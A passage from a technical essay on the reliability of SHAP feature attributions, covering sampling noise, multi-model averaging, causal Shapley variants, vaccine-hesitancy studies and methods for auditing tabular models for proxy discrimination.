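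Choosing the background records more carefully was less successful. Two methods designed to pick representative records left a lot of disagreement between rankings. A third, k-means clustering, replaces the records with a small set of typical ones and gave almost the same ranking every time. But it did so by consistently using a slightly different baseline from the full training data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, between 78% and 90% of its top-three lists differed from those computed with the full data.

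The researchers also tried conditional attribution on Diabetes. The top three stayed the same in 84% of pairs, compared with 77% for marginal attribution, so the sampling problem remained.

They didn't test TreeSHAP, even on the forests. Its interventional mode is exact, so repeating it with the same background sample gives the same result, though a new sample can still change the ranking. If Alharbi and colleagues used TreeSHAP, their plot probably contains little of this noise, but with Kernel SHAP it could contain a lot.

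Whether retraining the model or rerunning SHAP changes explanations more seems to depend on dataset size. Hwang and colleagues generally found that retraining had the larger effect on their two small datasets, and rerunning SHAP on the two large ones. Caraker and colleagues found the same for small data, with neural networks trained on 569 breast-cancer records. Across 20 networks, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. Across 20 runs of Kernel SHAP on one network, 11% were unstable with 50 background records and 4% with 200.

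Sampling noise is an error in the explanation of the model being audited. Using more background records, sampling more subsets or averaging over repeated runs can reduce it without changing what is being explained. Fixing the random seed only hides the noise, because the software then repeats the same result whether or not it is accurate.

### Averaging over many models

To handle variation between models, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models independently, computing each feature's global attribution in each model, and averaging the results. They call this method DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP).

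The full procedure trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, and selects up to 30 that use the features differently. A simpler alternative trains 30 models that differ only in their seeds. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found the two approaches equally stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.977 between repetitions, compared with 0.958 for the usual method of explaining the single best model. The improvement was much larger on the breast-cancer data, where the rank correlation rose from 0.376 to 0.925 with the full procedure and to about 0.86 with the simpler one.

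The researchers recommend at least 25 models, but the number needed depends on the features. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' attributions across models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. To keep the chance of the wrong order at 5%, the number of models must be at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the average difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the two tumour-size measures, the difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. In averages of 25 models, the order of the two measures still changed in 30% of comparisons. The paper reports no changes with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 presumably used the same models.

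If the features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models can settle the order, so the method has to report a tie. The suggested rule is to report one when the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. This gives up completeness to keep the ranking stable. A tie often reflects the evidence better, but it won't help an auditor who needs to know whether a model uses a proxy or the legitimate feature that resembles it.

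Averaging over models also does not remove the uncertainty from having only one sample of people. In a simulation that varied both the data and the seeds, Caraker and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in single-model attributions, and the data for 38%. After averaging, the model's share fell to 16% and the data's rose to 74%. A survey researcher would therefore need to resample the respondents as well as change the seed.

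The researchers tested averaging on simulated loan refusals. The applications included five types of income, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. They trained 25 models, and 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason depending on which model the lender consulted. Averaging over the models gave each applicant one answer, with types of income tied in 12% of cases.

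The result doesn't hold for every pair of correlated features. The paper's introduction suggests that income and the debt ratio would swap ranks about half the time in a typical credit model, but in another of its simulations they swapped only 8% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99.

For the applicant whose first notice cited low income, an averaged explanation might list income and the debt ratio together as the main reasons. The lender could retrain the model many times without having to change that wording, but only one of those models refused the loan. When somebody needs to know how a deployed model works, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's own attributions, with a warning about instability. If the model that refused the loan relied almost entirely on income, the applicant could pay off debts in response to the joint notice, apply again and be refused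 for the same reason.

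## Do the attributions say why people refuse a vaccine?

A health department that acts on a SHAP ranking takes much the same risk as the loan applicant who pays off debts. If distrust of the vaccine ranks first, the department may spend its budget building trust, but this will raise uptake only if distrust makes people refuse. Alharbi and colleagues drew conclusions of this kind about ethnicity, religion and politics from their forest's attributions.

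It helps to separate three questions:

- What does the model use to make its predictions?
- Which answers predict refusal?
- What causes people to refuse?

Marginal attribution shows which inputs the model uses. Conditional attribution comes closer to showing what predicts refusal, provided the model is accurate. Neither identifies what causes people to refuse. For example, owning a vaccination card holder would probably predict willingness very well, but giving people card holders wouldn't persuade them to get vaccinated.

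### When religion works through trust

Suppose that religiosity lowers trust in the vaccine, and that trust alone determines willingness. Trust is then a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Let religiosity $R$ and trust $T$ be scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let willingness $W$ have an average of 60:

$$T = -0.5R + e, \qquad W = 60 + 20T$$

Here $e$ stands for everything else that affects trust. A respondent with $R = 2$ and $T = -1$ has exactly the trust we would expect from someone so religious. Their willingness is 40, or 20 points below average.

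A model trained on both scores learns to use only trust, so trust gets a marginal attribution of −20 and religiosity gets 0. If the survey had no trust question, the best available model would be $60 - 10R$. It also predicts 40 for this respondent, but religiosity now gets −20. The attribution to religiosity changes because the questionnaire changed, even though religion affects people the same way in both cases.

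Real surveys rarely produce an attribution of exactly zero, partly because answers measure trust imperfectly. Suppose the recorded answer is $M = T + u$, where $u$ is random error with a variance of 0.75. The best prediction becomes

$$60 - 5R + 10M$$

For a respondent with $R = 2$ and $M = -1$, religiosity and trust now get −10 each. Religiosity still affects willingness only through trust, but the model uses it to correct the noisy trust answer. A sizeable marginal attribution for religion therefore doesn't show that religion has a separate effect.

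Questions that nearly restate the outcome, such as "Do you trust the vaccine?", make the problem worse. If a survey also asked "Will you get vaccinated?", a good model would rely almost entirely on the answer. The marginal attributions of ethnicity, religion and party would then all be near zero, whether or not culture is important.

### Adding causal assumptions

Two variants of the Shapley value try to give credit to causes that work through other features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function to

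$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The notation $do$ means that somebody sets the known features to these values instead of observing them. The missing features then respond as they would in the real world. The intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe, by contrast, changes only the entries in a record.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but instead average only over orders in which features that are known causes are added before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, so two equally informative features can get different shares of the attribution.

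For the religious respondent, both methods can give religiosity credit even when the model uses only trust. If religiosity comes first, it lowers the expected output by 20, and adding trust changes nothing further. If trust comes first, it is credited with the whole drop. Causal Shapley values average the two orders and give each feature −10. The asymmetric version allows only the order with religiosity first, so religiosity gets −20, as it did in the model without a trust question.

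These results assume that religiosity lowers trust, but there are other possible reasons for the correlation. Heskes and colleagues solve four cases for a linear model that uses only one of two features. Their formulas give these attributions for religiosity:

| Why religiosity and trust are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity lowers trust | 0 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
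| Low trust makes people more religious | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else affects both | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The survey data could be identical in all four cases. An analyst therefore has to choose a row using knowledge from elsewhere.

The conditional column is the same throughout because the method doesn't distinguish between the cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows that, with two features, conditional attribution is the average of the results for "the first causes the second" and "the second causes the first". Rozenfeld concludes that the method is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. That is a fair criticism of anyone who reads conditional attributions as causes, but it applies less if the analyst only wants to know what a feature helps to predict.

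Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with a model of daily bike rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the predicted rentals were similar. Marginal attribution explained both predictions mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

The asymmetric version can change a ranking substantially. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and put age, sex, native country and race ahead of all other features. Sex had a fairly small conditional attribution but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

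They also reverse the order to test for discrimination. In simulated university admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but the gap arose only because more women applied to the more competitive department. With department placed before gender, gender's attribution was close to zero. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record, and gender's attribution was clearly positive. Putting the mediator (here, department) first credits the earlier cause only with effects that don't pass through the mediator, while the opposite order credits it with all its effects.

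Asymmetric values depend on the assumed order of the features, even when one feature has no effect on the other. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets 1/4. If the analyst puts one feature first, that feature gets 0 and the other gets 1/2.

### What a causal graph has to contain

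The method of Heskes and colleagues doesn't require a complete causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the correlations within each group come from a shared cause or from mutual influence. The method of Frye and colleagues requires only the ordering, which can be partial.

Even a partial ordering of ethnicity, religion and party is open to dispute. A person's party can't change their ancestry, so it seems reasonable to put ethnicity first. But religion could come before or after party, since some people choose a party because of their faith and others leave a church over its politics. Family and region could also shape both. Consider the earlier model that used party but not religion, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. For a person at (1, 1), religion's attribution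 would be 0 if religion and party have a common cause, but 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the variant, if religion determines party.

Setting somebody's ethnicity to another value also has an unclear meaning. It might mean changing how a doctor perceives them, where they grew up, or how their community has experienced public health campaigns, and each change would affect trust differently. The vaccine study's question about feelings towards one's own ethnicity is even harder to interpret, because those feelings may be partly a result of how institutions have treated the person.

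*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by inferring the graph from the data. It argues that ordinary SHAP can make every correlated feature look like a direct contributor to lung cancer. But inferring a graph also requires assumptions, and Frye and colleagues warn that such methods vary widely in performance. They advise using causal information only after an expert has verified it, because a wrong ordering would cancel the benefits.

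Even with a correct causal graph, the attributions wouldn't show why people refuse a vaccine, because they explain the model's output and not the person's decision. Someone might refuse the vaccine because of a fear of needles and later adopt a conspiracy belief to justify it. The belief would help a model predict refusal even though it didn't cause the refusal.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example of a chain of this form, in which $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects $Y$. A model predicts $M$ from $X$ and $Y$. In the example, the model's output is 0.5 above its average, and the published values imply a conditional attribution of about 0.19 for $Y$. The causal version still gives $Y$ an attribution of 0.125, even though $Y$ has no effect on $M$.

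*Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature gets a causal Shapley value of zero if intervening on it never changes the expected output. But a feature can also get a zero when intervening on it does change the expected output, because its direct and indirect effects can cancel.

### A study of counties

Other vaccination studies differ from the 2023 classifier in whom they studied and what they asked, so comparing them can show how the ranking depends on the available features. *Applying Machine Learning and AI Explanations to Analyze Vaccine Hesitancy* (Lange and Lange, 2022) used data on 2,630 US counties to predict the share of adults who were fully vaccinated in September 2021. It used seven features: the Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population, the shares aged 20–25 and over 65, the share of households on food stamps, and the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote.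 None of these measured attitudes, so the ranking could not compare trust with culture and politics.

Lange and Lange compared a linear regression with a random forest. On counties kept back for testing, the average error was 8.3 percentage points for the regression and 7.8 for the forest. In the regression, a one-point rise in the Republican vote went with a 0.52-point fall in vaccination, and a one-point rise in the Black share of the population went with a 0.35-point fall. They call the Republican vote the strongest negative effect, but the coefficient for young adults was larger, at −0.63. Young adults may still have contributed less to the predictions if their share varied less between counties.

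A county's Hispanic share had a small positive effect in the regression, but in the forest the effect was clearly positive only in counties that were more than about 65% Hispanic.

Lange and Lange explained the forest with shapr, a package for the programming language R. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) note that almost all other SHAP software computes marginal attributions, while shapr concentrates on conditional ones. It can now compute causal and asymmetric values too. Lange and Lange cite version 0.2.0 but don't name the option they chose.

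Version 0.2.2 requires users to choose from four approaches, all conditional, according to its manual, *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values* (Sellereite, Jullum and Redelmeier, 2023). Only a non-default setting of one treats features as independent. The county attributions are therefore probably conditional, though the paper's description of switching features off inside the trees sounds more like TreeSHAP.

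Kemper County in Mississippi and Prince George's County in Maryland are both about 62% Black. The Black share lowered the predicted vaccination rate by 4.6 points in Kemper and raised it by 3.4 in Prince George's. Lange and Lange suggest that people living next to Washington may understand current affairs differently. But the model had no data on location or news habits. The difference could instead come from interactions with the other six features, or from conditional attribution, which depends on the other features' values even in a linear model.

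County results also don't describe individuals. Imagine a county where 10% of residents are Black and 70% of each ethnic group has had the vaccine. In another county, 60% are Black, there are fewer clinics, and 50% of each group has had it. In a model of these counties, vaccination would fall by 0.4 points for each one-point rise in the Black share, close to the estimate of 0.35. Yet Black and white residents of the same county are equally likely to have had the vaccine. Vaccination rates reflect access to clinics as well as willingness.

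### Where culture ranks once surveys ask about attitudes

Surveys of individuals avoid the problem with county averages. For *Taking a machine learning approach to optimize prediction of vaccine hesitancy*, Lincoln, Schlier and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,510 adults in Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2021. They left out people who gave the middle answer about their willingness to be vaccinated, and trained a random forest on the other 2,116.

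Belief in vaccine conspiracies ranked first. Shuffling those scores among respondents cut the forest's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the next feature, fear that others had harmful intentions in the pandemic. Political orientation and minority status were outside the top ten in both this test and the SHAP ranking.

We would expect such a low rank if culture works through attitudes, but also if culture has little influence. Retraining the model without the attitude variables can help distinguish these two cases. When Lincoln and colleagues removed all the mistrust variables, the forest's accuracy, averaged across the willing and hesitant groups, fell from 80% to 65% at a site left out of training. Political orientation and minority status still didn't reach the top ten.

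This is some evidence against a large hidden role for politics, but combining the sites may have obscured such a role. Right-wing views were associated with hesitancy at every site except Hong Kong, where they were associated with willingness. The study also recorded religious minority membership only as one kind of minority status, so it can't show how religion in general would rank.

In *Beyond binary*, Chiavenna, Leone and colleagues (2026) did ask about religious affiliation and attendance. They surveyed 5,552 adults in Italy and the United Kingdom in summer 2021 about vaccinating children, and sorted the answers into unwilling, undecided and willing. They computed SHAP values with fastshap, a package that gives marginal attributions.

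Among parents, friends' attitude to vaccination ranked first for all three categories, usually followed by confidence in vaccines. Among people without children under 18, the age of the child in the question ranked first. Religion didn't appear in any published list of the top six features. Religious affiliation was split across one-hot columns, which could have lowered its rank, but this wouldn't explain why religious attendance was also missing if attendance was a single ordered feature.

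The rank of political views depended heavily on the model. For undecided parents, right-wing leaning came 3rd in XGBoost, 11th in the random forest and 58th in a logistic regression. XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally accurate, at 66.4% and 65.5%, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either rank.

Saha, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Attitudes*, surveyed 720 adults in Alaska in 2024 and found that trust in the health care system was the strongest predictor of hesitancy. Only 112 respondents stated their ethnicity, so the researchers left it out of the models and it couldn't be ranked as a predictor. Their hesitancy score averaged 17 answers, some of them about political beliefs and trust in health institutions, so the trust feature partly predicted a score built from similar questions. Even so, the best model explained only 18% of the variation in the answers.

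| Study | Attitudes among the features? | Highest-ranked features | Culture and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and Lange | No | No overall SHAP ranking | Republican vote and Black share usually lower predictions |
| Lincoln and colleagues | Yes | Vaccine conspiracy beliefs | Political orientation and minority status outside the top ten |
| Chiavenna and colleagues | Yes | Friends' attitude (parents), child's age (others) | Religion in no published top six; politics varies by model |
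| Saha and colleagues | Yes | Trust in health care | Ethnicity left out |

When a model's inputs include attitudes, they mostly outrank cultural variables. The studies also differ in country, date and outcome, so the table can't show how much of the contrast comes from adding attitudes.

The direction of an effect can also mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a model in which eating a carbohydrate-rich breakfast lowers the predicted probability of diabetes. The breakfast is more likely to be a suppressor, a feature that makes another feature more informative, than to protect against the disease. Presumably, a high blood-sugar reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after such a breakfast.

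Something similar may have happened in the five-site study. People who doubted that others would follow the pandemic rules were slightly less willing to take the vaccine, with a correlation of −0.11. But in a regression that held all the other variables fixed, each one-standard-deviation increase in doubt was associated with 1.75 times the odds of willingness. That result doesn't show that making people more doubtful of others would make them more willing to take the vaccine.

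### Prediction and new hypotheses

A health agency can forecast vaccine refusal without knowing its causes. Lincoln and colleagues found that a model with 12 variables predicted about as well as one with all of them. When they trained it on four sites and tested it on the fifth, it correctly identified 82% of willing people and 79% of hesitant ones. An agency could use such results to shorten a survey or estimate how many appointments a clinic will need, as long as stated willingness matches what people later do.

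The studies can also guide data collection. For parents, Chiavenna and colleagues compared a model that used only the kind of information in administrative records with one that used only beliefs, trust and social influences. The first was 53% accurate and the second 62%, which suggests that agencies relying on existing records would miss useful information.

A high attribution can also help researchers choose what to test next. The high attribution for friends' attitude could mean that people follow their friends' views, but they may also choose like-minded friends or assume that their friends agree with them. Lincoln and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their own top result, since people may adopt vaccine conspiracy beliefs to justify a refusal they have already decided on.

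An experiment can settle causal questions that a SHAP ranking leaves open. In the Italian and British survey, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent a neutral message, a message about herd immunity or a message about the risk of infection, just before asking about vaccinating children. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in religion, politics and trust, so comparing their answers measures the messages' effect without a causal graph. The messages had small effects.

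## Can attributions reveal that a tabular model relies on a proxy?

Attributions should be better suited to auditing a model for proxies than to explaining why people refuse a vaccine, because a proxy audit is about the model itself. Suppose a health agency uses a model to score residents' willingness to be vaccinated and sends a nurse to talk to those with low scores. The agency leaves ethnicity out of the model to treat ethnic groups alike, but this may not be enough. Sharma points out that apparently neutral features such as surnames, ZIP codes and occupations can carry the same information.

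This agency's model uses only one feature, party. Half of the residents belong to ethnic group A and half to group B. The Democrats are favoured by 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and everyone else favours the Republicans. The model gives every Democrat a score of 0.82 and every Republican 0.58, so the average score is 0.70.

An auditor adds ethnicity to the list of features to explain. A Democrat in group A gets these attributions:

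| Method | Party | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution | 0.120 | 0 |
| Conditional attribution | 0.084 | 0.036 |

Ethnicity always gets a marginal attribution of zero because it is not an input to the model. Under the conditional value function, learning that someone belongs to group A raises their expected score from 0.70 to 0.772, and ethnicity gets half of that increase.

Suppose the agency could have trained this model in either of two towns. In the first, 82% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans are willing, in both ethnic groups, so party is a sound predictor. In the second, 90% of group A and 50% of group B are willing, whatever their party. Party predicts willingness there only because it is correlated with ethnicity, but a model trained on party alone learns the same two scores in either town.

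The two towns have the same model and the same mix of people, so they also have the same attributions. In the first town, an auditor who takes the conditional attribution of 0.036 to mean that party is a proxy for ethnicity would be wrong. In the second, the marginal attribution of zero is falsely reassuring, because the model has learned to use a proxy for ethnicity.

Attributions can't distinguish the towns because they explain only the model's outputs, not what people decided. The auditor could distinguish them by comparing Democrats in group A with Democrats in group B. In the first town, the two are equally willing. In the second, 90% of the Democrats in group A are willing, compared with 50% in group B. Even in the first town, the agency would have to decide whether to use party, since nurses would visit group B more often.

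Chen and colleagues suggested using conditional attribution to find a model's implicit dependence on an excluded feature, but they acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. Here, the auditor would learn just as much from the average scores, which are 0.772 for group A and 0.628 for group B.

### A zero under both methods

Conditional attribution can also completely miss a dependence on the protected attribute. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), gives a counterexample from a paper written with Carlos Mougan and others. One feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected attribute is the square of that feature, so it is either 1 or 4. In the simplest version, the model outputs the feature itself and ignores the protected attribute.

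The protected attribute's marginal attribution is zero because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional attribution is zero too. If we learn that the square is 4, the feature is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so the expected output is still 0.

One group nevertheless gets outputs of 2 or −2, while the other gets 1 or −1. If a lender approved everyone with an output above 1.5, half of the first group would get a loan and nobody in the second would. Conditional attribution misses this difference because it compares the groups' averages, which are the same.

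Ferrara also proves that a zero attribution is reliable in one case, a linear model whose features, including the protected attribute, are all independent. But a proxy is by definition correlated with the protected attribute, so this result is of little use for finding proxies.

### Testing for equal treatment

The researchers therefore examine the attributions of the other features. They say that a model achieves equal treatment if these attributions have the same distribution in each protected group. The test works as follows:

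1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take a model that is already in use.
2. On a second part, compute everyone's attributions for all the features except the protected attribute.
3. Train another classifier, called the inspector, to predict each person's protected group from those attributions.
4. On a third part, measure the inspector's AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.
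5. Use a statistical test to check whether the AUC is above 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

In the agency's model, party has a marginal attribution of 0.12 for Democrats and −0.12 for Republicans. An inspector could use these attributions to predict ethnicity with an AUC of 0.80, so the test detects a link that ethnicity's own marginal attribution does not show.

Comparing the distributions of attributions between two groups is a stricter test than comparing outputs. Attributions add up to the output minus the base value, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs must as well. But the outputs can have the same distribution even when the attributions don't, because differences in the attributions can cancel out in the total.

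The researchers first tried the test on simulated data with three features, the third of which was correlated with the protected attribute. When the outcome depended on all three, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the outcome depended only on the first two, the AUC stayed near 0.5. An inspector trained on the features themselves wrongly flagged a proxy in the second case, so using attributions helped distinguish proxies the model uses from available proxies it doesn't use.

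They then trained XGBoost models on Californian census data and compared pairs of racial groups. These are some of the results:

| Model predicts | Groups compared | AUC using attributions | AUC using outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| High income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Long commute | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

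When the researchers assigned people to groups at random in the income data, the AUC was 0.501. In the last two rows, the inspector could barely distinguish the groups by their outputs but could often distinguish them by their attributions.

It is debatable whether such a difference amounts to unequal treatment. In one example from the thesis, a model adds two features. One group tends to have a high value for the first and a low value for the second, and the other group tends to have the reverse. The model fails the test, although it applies the same sum to everybody. Marginal attributions in a linear model are rescaled feature values, so the inspector tests whether the features the model uses differ between groups, and in real data they nearly always do. The researchers made nine racial comparisons on the income data, and all were statistically significant.

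The test also can't distinguish the agency's two towns, since the AUC is 0.80 in both. It doesn't measure how large the model's reliance is, either. If party moved the score by only 0.001 in each direction, the AUC would still be 0.80.

Passing the test doesn't prove equal treatment either, because a poor inspector can miss a difference that exists. If the attributions are independent of the protected attribute, no inspector can beat chance, but an AUC near 0.5 may also mean the inspector was a poor choice. Logistic regression, which the researchers used for their main experiments, would get an AUC of exactly 0.5 on their own squared-feature counterexample, while a decision tree could separate the groups perfectly. On the income data, logistic regression did better, with an AUC of 0.821 compared with 0.634 for a decision tree inspecting the same XGBoost model. An auditor should therefore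 try several inspectors.

Ferrara reports that marginal and conditional attributions gave almost identical AUCs, such as 0.736438 and 0.736439 for income. But this comparison used linear models with linear inspectors. For a linear model, both kinds of attribution are usually different combinations of the same features, and a linear inspector can extract much the same information from either. The choice between marginal and conditional attributions could matter more for a forest.

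The auditor also needs to know each person's protected attribute. Many audits have to estimate race from other information, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that this can hide real disparities or create spurious ones.

### Changing the inputs

A more direct way to measure reliance is to change the inputs and see how the outputs change. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company that uses a classifier to choose whom to hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. An analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, and the share of women hired doesn't change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The classifier therefore relies on lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend as a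 business necessity.

If $Q$ is the quantity of interest, such as the share of women hired, then the influence of input $i$ is

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

where $X$ is the real data and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same data with input $i$ drawn at random from the population. The quantity can also be the gap between two groups' approval rates. The formula then identifies the inputs that create the gap.

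In an income model trained on US census data, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women more than randomising sex did. In a model that predicted whether young people had been arrested, drug history was correlated with race, but randomising it widened the racial gap. Removing every feature correlated with race would have made that gap worse.

Changing one input at a time can miss joint effects. If a model approves only older people with high incomes, changing just the age or just the income of a young person on a low income won't change the decision. For more than half of the 19,537 people that Datta, Sen and Zick examined in the census data, no single input had any influence on the outcome. They therefore also changed sets of inputs together and averaged the results with the Shapley formula, so their method is closely related to marginal attribution.

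It also misses attributes that are not inputs to the model. When the researchers removed gender from a logistic regression model of income, gender's influence fell from 0.036 to zero, but the correlation between gender and the model's output only fell from 0.218 to 0.215.

### Looking for a proxy inside the model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, propose a definition that combines association with influence. They illustrate the difficulty with banks that use applicants' ZIP codes in different ways:

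- One bank approves people from mostly white ZIP codes, which it uses in place of race.
- Another approves people from a set of ZIP codes that is unrelated to race.
- A third uses ZIP codes in place of race but hides this by also offering loans to people who show little interest in one.

The third bank might approve keen applicants from white areas and uninterested ones from black areas. If half of the applicants in each area are keen, the approval rate is 50% in both, so comparing approval rates doesn't reveal that the bank uses ZIP code. ZIP code and interest each get an attribution of +0.25 for everyone who is approved and −0.25 for everyone who is refused, whatever their race. The equal-treatment test therefore fails too, because no inspector could use these attributions to tell the groups apart.

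The proposed solution is to examine the intermediate calculations in the model's code. A model uses a proxy if the result of one of these calculations is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result can change the output. At the third bank, the step that checks whether a ZIP code is mostly white meets both conditions. The second bank's ZIP code check affects the decision but isn't associated with race.

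The association has to hold in both directions. The full ZIP code predicts race, for example, but it fails this requirement because race doesn't predict the full ZIP code. Without the requirement, nearly every model with enough inputs would count as using a proxy, because the inputs together usually predict race.

To allow for imperfect proxies, the researchers measure association on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much information the two variables share. They measure influence as the probability that the decision changes when a person's intermediate result is replaced with someone else's. If the health agency visits everyone who scores below 0.70, party has an association of 0.16 with ethnicity and an influence of 0.5 in both towns. The auditor must choose the thresholds, and a person must then judge whether any proxy use is acceptable. In the United States, for example, the law doesn't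 treat voluntary characteristics such as hairstyle as proxies, even when highly correlated with race.

The researchers also prove that no definition based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable:

- Using the protected attribute directly counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs doesn't change the verdict.
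- Adding an input that the model ignores doesn't change the verdict.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the protected attribute has no proxy use.

Marginal and conditional attributions depend only on the data and the model's outputs, so no rule that uses them to detect proxies can meet all four conditions.

The main drawback of the 2017 method is that an auditor needs the model's code, data that includes the protected attribute, and an owner who isn't trying to evade detection. SHAP doesn't need the code, but it also depends on the owner's honesty, because a developer can build a model whose attributions understate its reliance on a protected attribute. The 2017 method can also miss a proxy made up of many separate calculations that each have little influence.

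### Explaining a gap between groups

An auditor may see a gap, such as a lower approval rate for women, and want to know which features account for it. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses the Shapley value twice. It first treats groups as players and expresses the gap as a difference between two groups' Shapley values. It then divides each group's value among the features. A feature's contribution to the gap is the difference between its contributions to the two groups' values, and these differences add up to the whole gap.

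If men have the higher approval rate, a positive contribution widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. The separate figures for each group help show how reducing a feature's role would affect men and women. If income raises approval for both sexes, but more for men, reducing its role would narrow the gap but lower approval for both. If marital status raises approval for men and lowers it for women, reducing its role would raise women's approval and lower men's.

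On census income data, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that age and working hours mostly penalised women and that marital status mostly penalised men. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that randomising marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes. The studies trained different models and removed features in different ways, which may explain the difference. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that such a decomposition has only one right answer.

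For the health agency, a simple decomposition would compare party's average marginal attribution in the two ethnic groups. It is 0.072 in group A and −0.072 in group B, so party accounts for the entire gap of 0.144 in average scores. This is more informative than ethnicity's attribution of zero, but the result is the same in both towns, and the auditor still has to decide whether party is a good reason for the gap.

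### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected job applicant may care less about the average gap than about whether their own rejection was fair. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests individual decisions with a counterfactual swap. The auditor divides the features into legitimate qualifications and "protected proxies", which include the protected attributes themselves. The software then changes an applicant's protected proxies to the privileged group's values, leaves the qualifications alone and scores the applicant again. It flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the pass mark.

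The choice of baseline can change whether sex appears to have decided an outcome. Suppose being a woman lowers an applicant's score by 15 points, and a third of applicants are women. If the baseline is a man, the change attributed to sex is −15 for women and 0 for men. If the baseline is the average applicant, as in marginal attribution, it is −10 for women and +5 for men. Suppose a woman scored 38 and the pass mark was 50. Removing the amount attributed to sex raises her score to 53 with the first baseline, which is a pass, but only to 48 with the second, which is still a fail. The first baseline is the right one for testing whether a man with the same qualifications would have passed.

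Barach rejects the average baseline for a different reason, arguing that it could show a shift even for a decision that used no protected information. This is wrong, because changing an input the model ignores can't change the score.

Barach tested the method on logistic regression models trained on census income data and on criminal records, treating high income or low risk as a successful application. In the criminal data, race was the only protected attribute, and the average shift was zero for white defendants and −1.21 points for black defendants, as the privileged baseline implies. In the census data, however, the average shift for men was +7.49 points. With a male baseline, sex can't explain this shift, so it must come from race or age, or the baseline must differ from the one described.

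The flagged decisions raise the same doubt. In the census data, 8.0% of decisions changed, but only 0.9% were rejections that became passes. The rest must have gone from pass to rejection, which shouldn't happen if the baseline is the most favourable for every attribute. Age is a likely cause, since the study treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, though they may well have higher incomes.

The share of a decision's total SHAP attribution that comes from protected features can be a poor guide to whether the decision would change. When Barach used this share to find the decisions that would change, it had an AUC of 0.265, which is worse than random guessing. Someone far below the pass mark can have a large share of their attribution on protected features and still have no chance of passing. The size of the shift had an AUC of 0.963, but a high figure was almost guaranteed because the shift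 also defines which decisions count as changed.

Correcting the flagged decisions reduced the disparity but didn't remove it. In the census data, women's success rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications such as education and working hours, which are correlated with the protected attributes.

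The audit can find only the proxies that the auditor lists. If the health agency's auditor counts party as a legitimate feature, nobody's score changes and the model passes. Counting party as a proxy, with Democrats as the baseline, raises every Republican's score by 0.24. Caraker and colleagues also warn that the verdict may not hold for a retrained model.

### Do attributions help the people who review decisions?

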